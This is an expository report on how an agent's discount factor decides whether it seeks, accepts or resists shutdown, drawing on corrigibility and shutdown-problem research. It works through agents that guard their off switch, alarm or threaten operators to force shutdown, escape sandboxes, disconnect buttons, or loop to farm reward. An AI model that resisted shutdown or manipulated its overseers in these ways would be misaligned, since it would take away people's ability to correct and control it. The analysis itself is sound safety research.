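# How an agent's discount factor affects whether it seeks, accepts or resists shutdown

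## Rewards, discounting and the shutdown problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. Actions often bring reward only later, so the agent needs a rule for weighing later reward against earlier reward. The usual rule is a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step into the future. An agent with γ at 0 counts only immediate reward and is called myopic, while one with γ close to 1 is patient and values distant reward almost as much as immediate reward.

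Shutdown cuts off an agent's later reward, so γ also affects how much the agent loses when someone turns it off. Engineers often pick γ for mathematical convenience, but because of this effect it now also interests people who study whether advanced AI systems would let their operators switch them off.

### A robot with an off switch

Take a robot that sorts parcels and earns a reward of 1 on every time step until someone switches it off. Its situation at a given step is its *state*, and here there are only two, on and off. While it is on it has a choice of two *actions*. It can sort, which pays 1 and leaves it on, or it can press its own switch, which turns it off at once. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state: "always sort" is one policy and "press the switch now" is another. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent expects from that state onward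 if it sticks to the policy, with later rewards discounted. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. ("Markov" means that the current state and action fix the odds of what comes next, however the robot got there.)

The off state is terminal, meaning that an agent that enters it never leaves and takes no further actions. The termination payoff T is the total value of being off, counted from the moment the agent enters that state. By textbook convention, the reward is 0 at every step in the off state, so T is also 0. The mathematics doesn't require this convention, though. A designer can attach a bonus or penalty to being off, and a trained agent might come to value being off in a way that nobody chose.

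### The discounted return and the effective horizon

Write r_t for the reward t steps from now. The discounted return is

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … = Σ γ^t r_t

and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected G. For the robot that always sorts, every r_t is 1, and there is a quick way to add up the series. The robot gets 1 now, and one step later it faces exactly the same prospects again, which from today's standpoint are worth γ times as much. So its value V satisfies V = 1 + γV, which gives V = 1/(1−γ).

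The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the total weight of all present and future steps, and it roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks. The table gives it for three common settings of γ, along with the value, discounted to the present, that the robot would lose from a shutdown after 100 steps if T is 0.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight on a reward 100 steps away | Value lost if shutdown comes after 100 steps |
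|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 905 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies the discounted reward the agent would lose from that shutdown by more than three million.

In each row, rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a formula for the number of steps to count before the remainder drops below a chosen error. For the robot at γ = 0.99, capturing all but 1% of the value takes 459 steps, more than four times the effective horizon.

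Since γ applies per step, we can infer little from it about an agent's patience in ordinary time until we know how long a step lasts. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and more than three months for a system that makes one decision a day.

Setting γ = 1, which means no discounting, works fine for tasks that always end. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, uses the same discounted sum over an episode of fixed length and allows γ to equal 1. But if a robot might sort parcels forever, its total reward becomes infinite, and so does the total for another robot that earns 2 per step, so the totals can't be used to rank them. One remedy is to compare average reward, the long-run reward per step, and that criterion treats shutdown differently.

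### Discounting as a chance of stopping

The discounted return also equals the expected total reward of a robot that does not discount but has a 1−γ chance of stopping for good after each step. The robot is certain to collect the first reward. It collects the second only if it survives the first step, which has probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on, so its expected total is Σ γ^t r_t. At γ = 0.99, the robot has a 1% chance of stopping after each step and runs for 100 steps on average, which equals the effective horizon.

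Engineers sometimes use this reading to choose γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a process with one-hour time steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998. Long-lived industrial systems therefore tend to need discount factors extremely close to 1.

An agent's beliefs about what will happen are represented by the transition probabilities in its model, and γ is a separate number that weights the outcomes. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore need not believe it has a 1% chance of being stopped at each step. Such a chance, without discounting, would give the same expected total reward, but the two are no longer equivalent once the agent can change the risk of being stopped.

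Suppose two robots each receive 1 unit of reward per step and value their future at 100. The first does not discount but has a 1% chance of being shut down after each step. The second has γ = 0.99 and no chance of being shut down. If a part could halve the risk of shutdown, the first robot would give up as much as 100 units of reward to get it, because its expected total would rise from 100 to 200. The second would give up nothing, because it has no risk to reduce. If an agent discounts by γ and also faces a shutdown hazard of p per step, each further step multiplies the weight of reward by γ(1−p), but the agent could try to remove only the hazard.

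Dewanto and Gallagher give "someone shutting down a robot" as an example of the random endings that γ can represent, provided the ending does not depend on the agent's states or actions. A constant γ makes the chance of stopping the same in every state, whatever the agent does. An agent that can hide its off switch or talk its operator out of using it violates that condition. Treating discounting as a chance of shutdown is therefore useful for calculating total reward, but it doesn't reliably predict how an agent would behave around its own off switch.

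Learning algorithms give another reason to distinguish discounting from belief. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that it produces agents that act as if they will always choose optimally in future. Such agents in effect disregard the possibility that someone will change their policy, and setting γ below 1 does not make them account for it.

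### The shutdown problem

In October 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* introduced "corrigibility" as a new problem area. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) treats the shutdown problem as part of this larger problem and defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The agent does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

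Soares and colleagues used a shutdown button as a small test case, though they did not expect real agents to have literal buttons. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's payoff comes from its ordinary goal. If they do, the agent gets a separate payoff for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will accept some loss to prevent the button from being pressed if the shutdown payoff is too low, and to get it pressed if that payoff is too high. In the second case, it might deliberately do harm to alarm the programmers.

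The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, cuts the task down to three conditions. The problem is to design a powerful agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In this report, an agent is *shutdownable* if it satisfies the first two conditions, *shutdown-averse* if it acts to prevent the button press, and *shutdown-seeking* if it acts to cause the press. The three conditions are weaker than corrigibility, since they do not require the agent to repair a broken button or allow itself to be modified. The third condition makes the problem hard, because even a paperweight meets the first two. Thornley worries that if safe agents turn out to be useless, developers will build useful agents that are not safe.

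Agents with very different goals could share a reason to avoid shutdown, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Thornley quotes Stuart Russell's version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests, defines the shutdown problem as building useful agents that do not resist being shut down. This definition leaves out agents that want to be shut down. The omission matters for a study of discounting because a modest payoff for shutting down may be enough to tempt an impatient agent.

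Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the short argument proves less than its users want. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, and showing that staying on serves one of them does not show that it serves them as a whole. To conclude that catastrophe would follow, one must also argue that agents would resist shutdown when continuing would be disastrous, even though a disaster would set back many of the goals an agent might have. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its operators to shut it down. The objection to the inference to catastrophe is fair, but it does not settle the narrower question of whether an agent with given values would favor or resist shutdown, and how strongly.

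### Three things called discounting

The literature uses the word "discounting" for three different things.

- *A setting of the training algorithm.* An engineer chooses this γ, often just to keep sums finite or to make learning more stable, and it need not reflect anything that the designers want the system to value.
- *The time preference of the agent that results.* This is how the trained system in fact trades earlier gains against later ones.
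- *A discount across repeated episodes.* The training scheme DReST uses one to pay an agent less for choosing the same lifetime length over and over, which is a separate matter from how much later steps count within a lifetime.

It takes an argument or an experiment to show that the discount factor used in training shapes the agent's own time preference. Thornley models an agent that has already finished training and treats its patience as a feature of its preferences. He then suggests that training agents on time-discounted reward is a promising way for developers to make them impatient. There is some evidence that the discount factor used in training affects behaviour. *ProCredit* (2026), a study of training methods for language-model agents, describes discounting as a "length tax" because an extra turn that changes nothing still delays every later reward by one turn, and so lowers the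 return. Compared with γ = 1, discounting led to shorter runs at all three levels of task difficulty. But a habit of finishing tasks quickly is much narrower than a general preference for early reward, and it is weak evidence of how the same agent would respond to an off switch.

### Direction and strength

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts only once after the programmers decide, so time preference has little effect. When the parcel robot faces the same button, γ matters because the value of staying on is a discounted sum of rewards over many steps. If being off is worth 0, the robot prefers to stay on at every γ. The discount factor changes only how much reward it would give up to stay on, which is up to 10 units at γ = 0.9 and up to 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

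If being off is worth 50, the robot with γ = 0.9 presses its own switch, because it values a lifetime of sorting at only 10. With γ = 0.99, it values the same lifetime at 100 and would give up some reward to keep the switch out of reach. Nothing else differs between the two cases, so the change in γ alone reverses the robot's preference. When does γ determine the direction of an agent's preference about shutdown, and when does it determine only the strength?

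## When an agent prefers ending to continuing

The parcel robot does better by pressing its own switch than by working if T is greater than the value of staying on. If the reward is a constant r per step, that value is r/(1−γ). Changing γ affects the value of staying on but not T, so it can change which option is better.

Suppose the robot works for n steps and then presses the switch. It collects r on each of those steps and then T, which by that time has a weight of γ^n:

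r(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) + γ^n T = r/(1−γ) + γ^n (T − r/(1−γ))

The first term on the right is what the robot would get by never stopping. The bracket is its gain or loss from stopping, and the weight γ^n shrinks as n grows. If T exceeds r/(1−γ), stopping is a gain, so the robot does best to stop immediately, at n = 0. If T is smaller, stopping is a loss, and the robot does best never to stop. If the two are equal, it is indifferent to when it stops.

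The same rule is easier to use when stated for a single step. Waiting one more step gives the robot r but delays T by a step, which lowers T's discounted value by (1−γ)T. So the robot waits if r is greater than (1−γ)T. A chance that an operator will switch it off in the meantime doesn't change this rule, as long as T is the same whoever presses the switch.

### When γ decides the direction

The table applies the rule to four robots. (The numbers here and in the later worked examples are illustrations and come from no published study.)

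| Reward per step (r) | Termination payoff (T) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Never presses the switch |
| −1 | 0 | Presses at once, at every γ |
| 1 | 50 | Presses at once if γ is below 0.98 |
| −1 | −50 | Presses at once if γ is above 0.98 |

With T at 0, the sign of r settles the matter, and γ changes only how strongly each robot prefers its choice.

The third robot presses the shutdown button at γ = 0.9 but keeps running at γ = 0.99. Its preference switches at γ = 0.98, where 1/(1−γ) equals 50. Below that value, it discounts later rewards so heavily that it prefers the immediate payoff from shutdown to the rewards from continuing to run.

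In the fourth case, patience has the opposite effect and leads the robot to choose shutdown. Being off has a value of −50, perhaps because the designer attached a penalty to shutdown, and every step of work gives a reward of −1. At γ = 0.9, working forever has a value of −10, so the robot keeps working. At γ = 0.99, working forever has a value of −100, so the robot shuts down. Making this robot impatient in the hope that it would accept shutdown would instead make it keep working.

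The agent's preference switches at γ = 1 − r/T, where T is the reward for ending and r is the reward for each step of continuing. This value lies between 0 and 1 only if r and T have the same sign and T is larger in absolute value. Otherwise, γ affects only the strength of the preference, which is the gap between T and r/(1−γ).

### Rewards that change over time

Real tasks rarely pay the same on every step. Suppose the robot must first spend ten steps clearing a jam, at −1 a step, and then earns 1 a step forever. With T at 0, staying on is worth

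−(1 − γ^10)/(1−γ) + γ^10/(1−γ) = (2γ^10 − 1)/(1−γ)

The job's value is positive only if γ^10 is more than one half, which requires γ above about 0.933. A robot with γ = 0.9 values the job at −3 and presses the switch. With γ = 0.99, it values the job at 81 and would give up reward to keep the switch out of reach. So γ can determine whether a robot seeks or resists shutdown even when being off is worth zero, as long as the reward stream contains both gains and losses.

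The answer also depends on when the robot gets to choose. If someone disables the switch for the first four steps, the impatient robot has only six bad steps left when the switch works again. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53, just over one half, it prefers to carry on. With the same γ, the robot would press its switch at the start of the job but try to keep it from being pressed four steps later.

With a constant stream of rewards, the robot never prefers to work for a while and then stop, because it compares r with (1−γ)T at every step and neither number changes. With declining rewards, it can. For example, a robot that is wearing out might receive rewards of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0, where they stay, with T = 45. At γ = 0.9, delaying shutdown by one step loses 4.5 of its value, so the robot works for the six steps with rewards of 5 or more and then switches itself off. That plan is worth about 60,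 compared with 45 for stopping at once and 41 for never stopping. Greater patience only postpones the shutdown in this example. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay loses only 0.45, so the robot works through all ten steps with positive rewards before switching itself off.

An agent's choice can therefore depend on whether it controls when it shuts down. If the wearing-out robot with γ = 0.9 had to choose between shutting itself down now and never doing so, it would shut down now, even though it would prefer to work for six more steps first. An observer who offered it only those two options might conclude that it wants to shut down immediately.

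### From preference to action

An agent's preference between two outcomes doesn't by itself show that the agent will act on it. Thornley proved a theorem that connects preference to action, and Thorstad restates it with three options: leave the shutdown button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make a press more likely. The agent reliably acts to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably acts to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

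The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares about the results of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, any difference in value between staying on and shutting down is enough to make the agent tamper if tampering is free. With r = 1 and T = 50, a robot with γ = 0.981 gains under 3 units from staying on and one with γ = 0.999 gains 950, yet both would block the button. The size of the gain matters only when tampering requires giving up some reward.

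Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes an agent whose operators have just asked it to shut down. The request should raise the agent's estimate of the chance that continuing would end in disaster, and many agents would then prefer to be off. Agents that care about people's wishes might also object to tampering after a request, which would violate the assumption that they are indifferent to tampering itself.

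Both replies work only if the agent has suitable values, and for the first it must also be somewhat patient. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to a disaster 100 steps away, so even if it believed the warning completely, the warning would hardly change the value it places on staying on.

### What being off is worth

Each example so far has used a convenient value of T. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent for which the mathematics determines T. AIXI can learn any computable environment, but no real computer could run it. At each step the agent acts and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward.

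The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If it assigns 0.7 to one percept and 0.2 to the only other, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability of death, after which the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

They then prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent off state with a reward of 0. Suppose a second environment is the same except that the missing 0.1 is the probability of entering such a state. The expected reward then has extra terms, one for each way of being dead, but each is multiplied by 0, so any plan has the same value in both environments. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth exactly 0, although nothing in its design refers to death.

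Two more theorems apply to a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death when another action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it will take a fatal action whenever one is available. The proofs use only the signs of the rewards, so the results hold for any discounting that keeps the totals finite. They extend the first two rows of the table above to a far more general setting.

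The theorems cover certain death, but an agent that merely faces some risk of death must also estimate that risk. Martin and colleagues found that AIXI's estimate of the danger along the path it actually follows goes to 0 in the long run, even if the danger is real. This happens because AIXI never observes its own death, so each dangerous step it survives makes a safe world look more likely. It need not conclude that it is immortal, since it can still believe that jumping off a cliff for the first time would kill it. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step and T at 0, staying on is worth about 50 if it expects a 1% chance of shutdown at every step, and 100 once it expects none, so its aversion to shutdown can double with no change in γ or the rewards.

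### Moving the zero point

Engineers often rescale rewards or add a constant to them, and usually this is harmless. If every plan lasts equally long, adding c to each reward raises the value of every plan by the same amount and leaves their order alone. It isn't harmless when one of the plans is to stop. A constant c on every step raises the value of staying on by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ)

while T stays where it was. Moving AIXI's rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 leaves all the differences between them intact, yet it turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues therefore describe the reward range as a setting for the agent's drive to preserve itself.

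The effect grows with the discount factor. Taking 0.01 off every reward lowers the value of staying on by 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.999. A shift can also change which option the agent prefers. The robot with r = 1 and T = 50 prefers to stay on when γ is above 0.98, but if a designer takes half a unit off every reward, that threshold rises to 0.99. At γ = 0.985, the robot would guard its switch before the change and press it afterwards.

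A designer can avoid this by adding c to the reward in the off state too. Then T also moves by c/(1−γ), and the comparison is unchanged. It depends on how much better or worse it is at each step to be on than off. A reward of 0 has no special meaning until somebody, or some convention, assigns it to the off state. In trained agents, the same problem appears as a bias in the reward.

### If missing probability means ignorance

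Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability should count as death. Some of AIXI's hypotheses may have stopped making predictions. In that case the agent doesn't know what comes next, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. One cautious approach is to assign it to the worst continuation, and the Choquet integral, the mathematical tool they use, does this here.

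When rewards can be 0 but never negative, the new interpretation leaves the values the same. The worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value that death had. The agent therefore avoids the gap in its predictions as much as the earlier agent avoided death.

The two readings can lead to different choices when 0 is not among the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. They weight the first reward by one half and halve the weight at each later step, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability is read as death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. On the worst-case reading, the agent assigns the missing probability the lowest reward it considers possible, which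 is 1 per step. This raises the value of always taking the risk to 4/3, so the agent takes it.

With negative rewards, the change has the opposite effect. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so an agent that assumes the worst has no reason to seek situations where probability is missing. The death-seeking result therefore depends on reading missing probability as death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. They don't consider their own reading settled either, because ignorance alone doesn't require an agent to be pessimistic.

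The perilous environment also shows why non-negative rewards don't guarantee caution. If missing probability is interpreted as death, and the risky action gives a reward of 3 while the safe one gives 2, an agent takes the risk when γ is below 0.5 and chooses the safe action when γ is higher. The agent still avoids certain death at every γ, but γ determines how much risk of death it accepts for a higher reward.

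### Agents whose goal is shutdown

Martin and colleagues suggested using a death-seeking agent to limit self-improvement. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would need to define in advance which capabilities were dangerous. They admitted that such an agent would itself be a hazard and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be hard.

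Goldstein and Robinson (2024) developed the idea into a full proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They would give an AI system the single final goal of being shut down, then place obstacles in its way that the operators remove once it has done useful work. If the system becomes able to get past the obstacles by itself, it shuts down and does no harm. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. As long as the system can't hack, its best route to the button is to do its job. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, and the operators find out that it can hack.

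The main attraction of shutdown as a goal is that a system can completely finish it. Goldstein and Robinson contrast it with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips. A system with that goal can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep using more resources to make and check paperclips in order to remove any remaining doubt. They call this entrenchment. A system that has shut down can't do this. They also think shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing, and easier to train than the exact balance of payoffs needed to compensate an agent for shutdown.

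In the stopping formula, the proposal sets T above the value of staying on. How urgently the agent seeks shutdown then depends on how the designer does this. Goldstein and Robinson mention two ways.

- *A large reward for pressing the button.* With r = 0 and T positive, the agent wants to stop at once at every γ below 1, and a delay of n steps costs it (1 − γ^n)T. Ten steps of delay cost 65% of the payoff at γ = 0.9, about 10% at γ = 0.99 and 1% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 they cost nothing. The undiscounted agent wants to be off eventually but doesn't care when.
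- *Negative rewards while the agent is on.* Ten steps at −1 cost 6.5 units at γ = 0.9 and 10 units at γ = 1. Every step costs something in itself, so the agent still prefers sooner to later when it doesn't discount.

The two designs also give the agent different attitudes to being restarted. An agent that gets a reward for each press may welcome a restart as a chance to press again. Goldstein and Robinson worry that training could produce an agent that tries to maximize its number of shutdowns. An agent that loses reward whenever it is on has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it on again.

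### Preparation before shutdown

An agent cannot entrench itself after a successful shutdown, but it could do so beforehand. Goldstein and Robinson consider a system that expects its operators never to let it try again if an attempt to shut down fails. Such a system might have reason to disempower humanity first. They answer that this would usually be self-defeating because people might notice and block it, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown now would be more reliable than an elaborate one later. The operators could also let the system shut down.

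How long an agent will prepare before trying to end depends on γ. Suppose an attempt now has a 90% chance of success, n steps of preparation would raise the chance to 99%, and failure is final. Preparing is worthwhile if 0.99γ^n is more than 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the agent won't prepare for even one step. It will prepare for up to 9 steps at γ = 0.99 and up to 95 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, it will prepare for any number of steps if doing so raises its chance of success at all.

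An undiscounted agent may even have no best plan. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward of 1 − 1/t by acting at step t. It should act at some point, but at every step it would do better to wait for the next one. If we read the reward as the chance that a shutdown succeeds after t steps of preparation, an undiscounted agent would prepare forever. A discounting agent waits only while t² is less than its effective horizon, so it acts at step 4 if γ is 0.9 and at step 32 if γ is 0.999.

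Eric Zhang independently made a similar proposal in a 2023 forum post, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, named after a cartoon character who wants only to finish his task and cease to exist. A critic argued that any wish to end, unless it was completely myopic, would lead a powerful system to destroy the world so that nobody could revive it. Zhang replied that the system was meant to be very myopic. The critic thought that even a myopic system might build a second, less myopic one to do the job for it.

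The arithmetic of discounting supports the critic's point about patience, but not the claim that myopia must be complete. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit on every step it is on, and someone will restart it permanently 100 steps after it shuts down. At the time of shutdown, the discounted loss from the restart is almost nothing at γ = 0.9 and 905 units at γ = 0.999, the same as the parcel robot loses from a shutdown after 100 steps. An agent can therefore be well short of fully myopic and still have almost no reason to guard against a distant restart. But discounting doesn't stop it from guarding against a restart that comes soon, or from causing harm when the harmful route is the quickest.

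### Agents that force their own shutdown

Operators tend to switch off systems that misbehave, which gives a shutdown-seeking agent a reason to misbehave. Soares and colleagues rejected a high payoff for shutdown because of this danger. A shutdown-seeking agent also has little to lose by threatening people, since operators would naturally respond by shutting it down, which is what it wants. A system that wanted money for a staple factory, by contrast, would lose out if its threats led to shutdown.

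Discounting increases the temptation to provoke a shutdown when earning one honestly takes a long time. Suppose the operators promise shutdown after a task of 1,000 steps. The agent could instead spend 10 steps trying to alarm them, with a 50% chance that they switch it off and a 50% chance that they never do. Finishing the task is the better choice only if γ^1000 is more than half of γ^10, which requires γ above about 0.9993. An agent with γ = 0.99 values finishing the task at 0.004% of T and trying to alarm the operators at 45% of T.

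A designer therefore needs the agent to be patient enough to work towards its shutdown but impatient enough not to spend a long time preparing for it. This is easier when the task is short, and for long tasks there may be no value of γ that meets both conditions.

Goldstein and Robinson think manipulation is manageable because an agent that forces its own shutdown shows its designers a flaw in its environment, which they can correct before starting again. One correction would be a "slow shutdown", in which operators respond to misbehaviour by cutting the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the process. Misbehaviour would then be the slower route to shutdown, which is the agent's goal.

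A slow shutdown deters bad behaviour through delay, so it does little to deter a patient agent. Suppose an agent wants to be shut down. Honest work takes 100 steps and leads to shutdown 90% of the time, while bad behaviour takes 5 steps and always leads to a slow shutdown. For the agent to prefer honest work, the slow shutdown must last at least 106 steps if the discount factor γ is 0.99, and at least 201 if γ is 0.999. If γ is 1, no finite length is enough, because the agent loses nothing by waiting, and honest work lowers its chance of shutdown from 100% to 90%.

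The reply is also more convincing when the misbehaviour does little harm. If an agent that should be drawing cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers learn something from it. If the agent does serious damage, shutting it down afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may be impossible to design good obstacles for a superintelligent system. They also suggest a more modest approach, in which developers build shutdown-seeking systems to test their methods and then deploy systems with other goals. This avoids deploying agents that keep trying to get themselves switched off, but the deployed systems lack the safeguard.

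In the discussion of Zhang's post, the critic also argued that bargaining with an agent by offering shutdown in return for work amounts to threatening to keep it running if it refuses. A sufficiently sophisticated agent might adopt a policy of never giving in to such threats, since designers would then have less reason to build it. Zhang proposed making the agent want to do the task for its own sake, only less than it wants to shut down. The critic replied that anyone able to instil such a precise mixture of goals could probably make an agent safe more directly.

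Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, wants shutdown to be quick and graceful, with little effect on the rest of the world. He proposes putting the system inside two nested sandboxes, software enclosures that limit what it can reach. The inner one is weak enough that a system with any worrying ability could escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. A system that fails to reach the button falls back on its second goal, being helpful. He worries that a system able to shut down might delay, perhaps to prepare the world for its plan or to release other AI systems that will check that it is really off.

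A discount factor below 1 is one way to make a "quick" exit part of the goal, but it doesn't encourage a "graceful" exit and can discourage one. At γ = 0.9, a clean exit that takes 20 steps is worth 12% of T, while a destructive exit that takes one step is worth 90%. Conitzer's design deals with this by making the clean exit the fast one. He also prefers escape puzzles that a system either solves right away or never solves, because otherwise people might come to depend on a system for years before it solved the puzzle.

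Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme would keep dangerous systems from ever being built, and he acknowledges how much it assumes. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which a system can already open the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between the two levels before they build anything stronger. That system must choose to escape and press the button immediately, and its developers must then stop. Of these assumptions, time preference affects only the immediate press. Conitzer notes that training could also undermine it. For instance, a system that had learned to complete every objective it receives might put off its shutdown until it had finished the second objective.

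Training might turn a shutdown-seeking agent into one that avoids shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that learns to value pressing the button rather than the shutdown that follows, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and press it repeatedly. If each press gives the same reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 would spend up to 21 steps disconnecting the button before pressing it, and one with γ = 0.99 would spend up to 458.

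*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a subtler version. People who judge an agent's behaviour tend to approve of progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself, so a reward function learned from their judgements may also reward progress. An agent whose designers want it to shut down would then earn reward for each step towards shutdown, and it could keep running in order to take more such steps. The shutdown example is hypothetical, but agents trained on a learned reward have behaved similarly in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs a ladder to reach a key, and the agents stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, collecting reward for having nearly reached the key.

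This is the third robot from the table. If apparent progress gives a reward of 1 per step and shutdown gives 50, an agent with γ below 0.98 finishes the job and shuts down. A more patient agent keeps making apparent progress for as long as it is allowed to.

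## What trained reinforcement learners do when an episode can end

The stopping rule describes an agent that already knows the value of every plan, but a trained agent has to estimate those values from experience. It usually learns in episodes, which are runs that begin from a reset and finish when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The end of an episode stops all further reward within that run, as shutdown would, but it is an imperfect stand-in for shutdown because a new episode normally follows. Researchers have seen trained agents end their runs early, prolong them and disable the switch that would stop them. Few of these experiments changed only γ, so many of their findings concern the sign of the rewards and how the software handles the last step.

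### The value that software gives to the end

Many algorithms learn by temporal differences. After each step, they move their estimate of a state's value towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. After the last step, the agent has no further experience from which to learn the next value, so standard software libraries use zero. Programmers who use these libraries in effect set T to 0, often without thinking about it.

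Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, measured how much this convention matters. One task was to balance a simulated double pendulum for a positive reward of at most 10 per step. A second version subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was positive. The average score, measured on the original scale, fell from 5,500.9 to 35.6 with one learning algorithm and from 8,662.3 to 35.5 with another. Scores this low suggest that the pendulum fell within a handful of steps.

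Subtracting the constant made a quick fall the best policy, with no change in γ. The value of having fallen stayed at 0, so the subtraction moved the zero point, as in the earlier examples. Kobayashi thinks a constant offset should leave the best policy unchanged, but here it did not, and the agents had correctly solved the problem as implemented.

The same thing happened on a real robot, a chain of five motorized joints that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. Its rewards were always negative, and the episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. With the value after failure set to zero, the robot learned to exceed that limit as fast as it could. Kobayashi then set the value after failure below the value of carrying on. With this change, the robot learned to swing while keeping its current down, and the two pendulum scores with negative rewards rose to 6,019.9 and 8,132.1.

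### Survival bias and termination bias

The problem is harder to spot when the rewards are learned. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert. The higher D is, the more reward the agent earns. Some versions compute the reward as −log(1−D), which is never negative, and others as log D, which is never positive.

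Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that using either formula with a zero for the terminal state can push the agent towards a particular behaviour whatever the demonstrations show. An agent with only positive rewards tends to prolong the episode, while one with only negative rewards tends to end it as soon as it can. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

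The strength of survival bias depends on γ. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The agent could instead step back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move. Stepping back earns roughly nothing, because the expert never does it, but the repeated move earns its reward again. If the first move pays r₁ and the final move pays r₂, going straight to the goal is better only if

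r₁ < r₂(1−γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal would earn more than looping only if r₁ were about 2% of r₂ or less. With a fully trained discriminator, r₁ is about 63% of r₂, so the agent gains by looping. With those rewards, going straight to the goal would earn more only if γ were below about 0.73.

Jena and colleagues get a similar threshold for an idealized discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. One step from the end, the agent can take R and finish, or it can alternate between wrong and right actions forever. Alternating gives rewards of 0, R, 0, R and so on, for a discounted total of γR/(1−γ²). This is at least as good as finishing once γ reaches 0.618, and almost 50 times as good at γ = 0.99. As with the parcel robot, a patient agent gives up a single reward for a stream of rewards that are each smaller after discounting. Both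 thresholds come from algebra, though, and the training experiments in these papers mainly compared reward formulas.

Survival bias can also make an agent look skilled. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every action, so the agent earned the same positive reward on each step and learned nothing about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. On simulated robot-arm tasks, where the aim was to finish quickly, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

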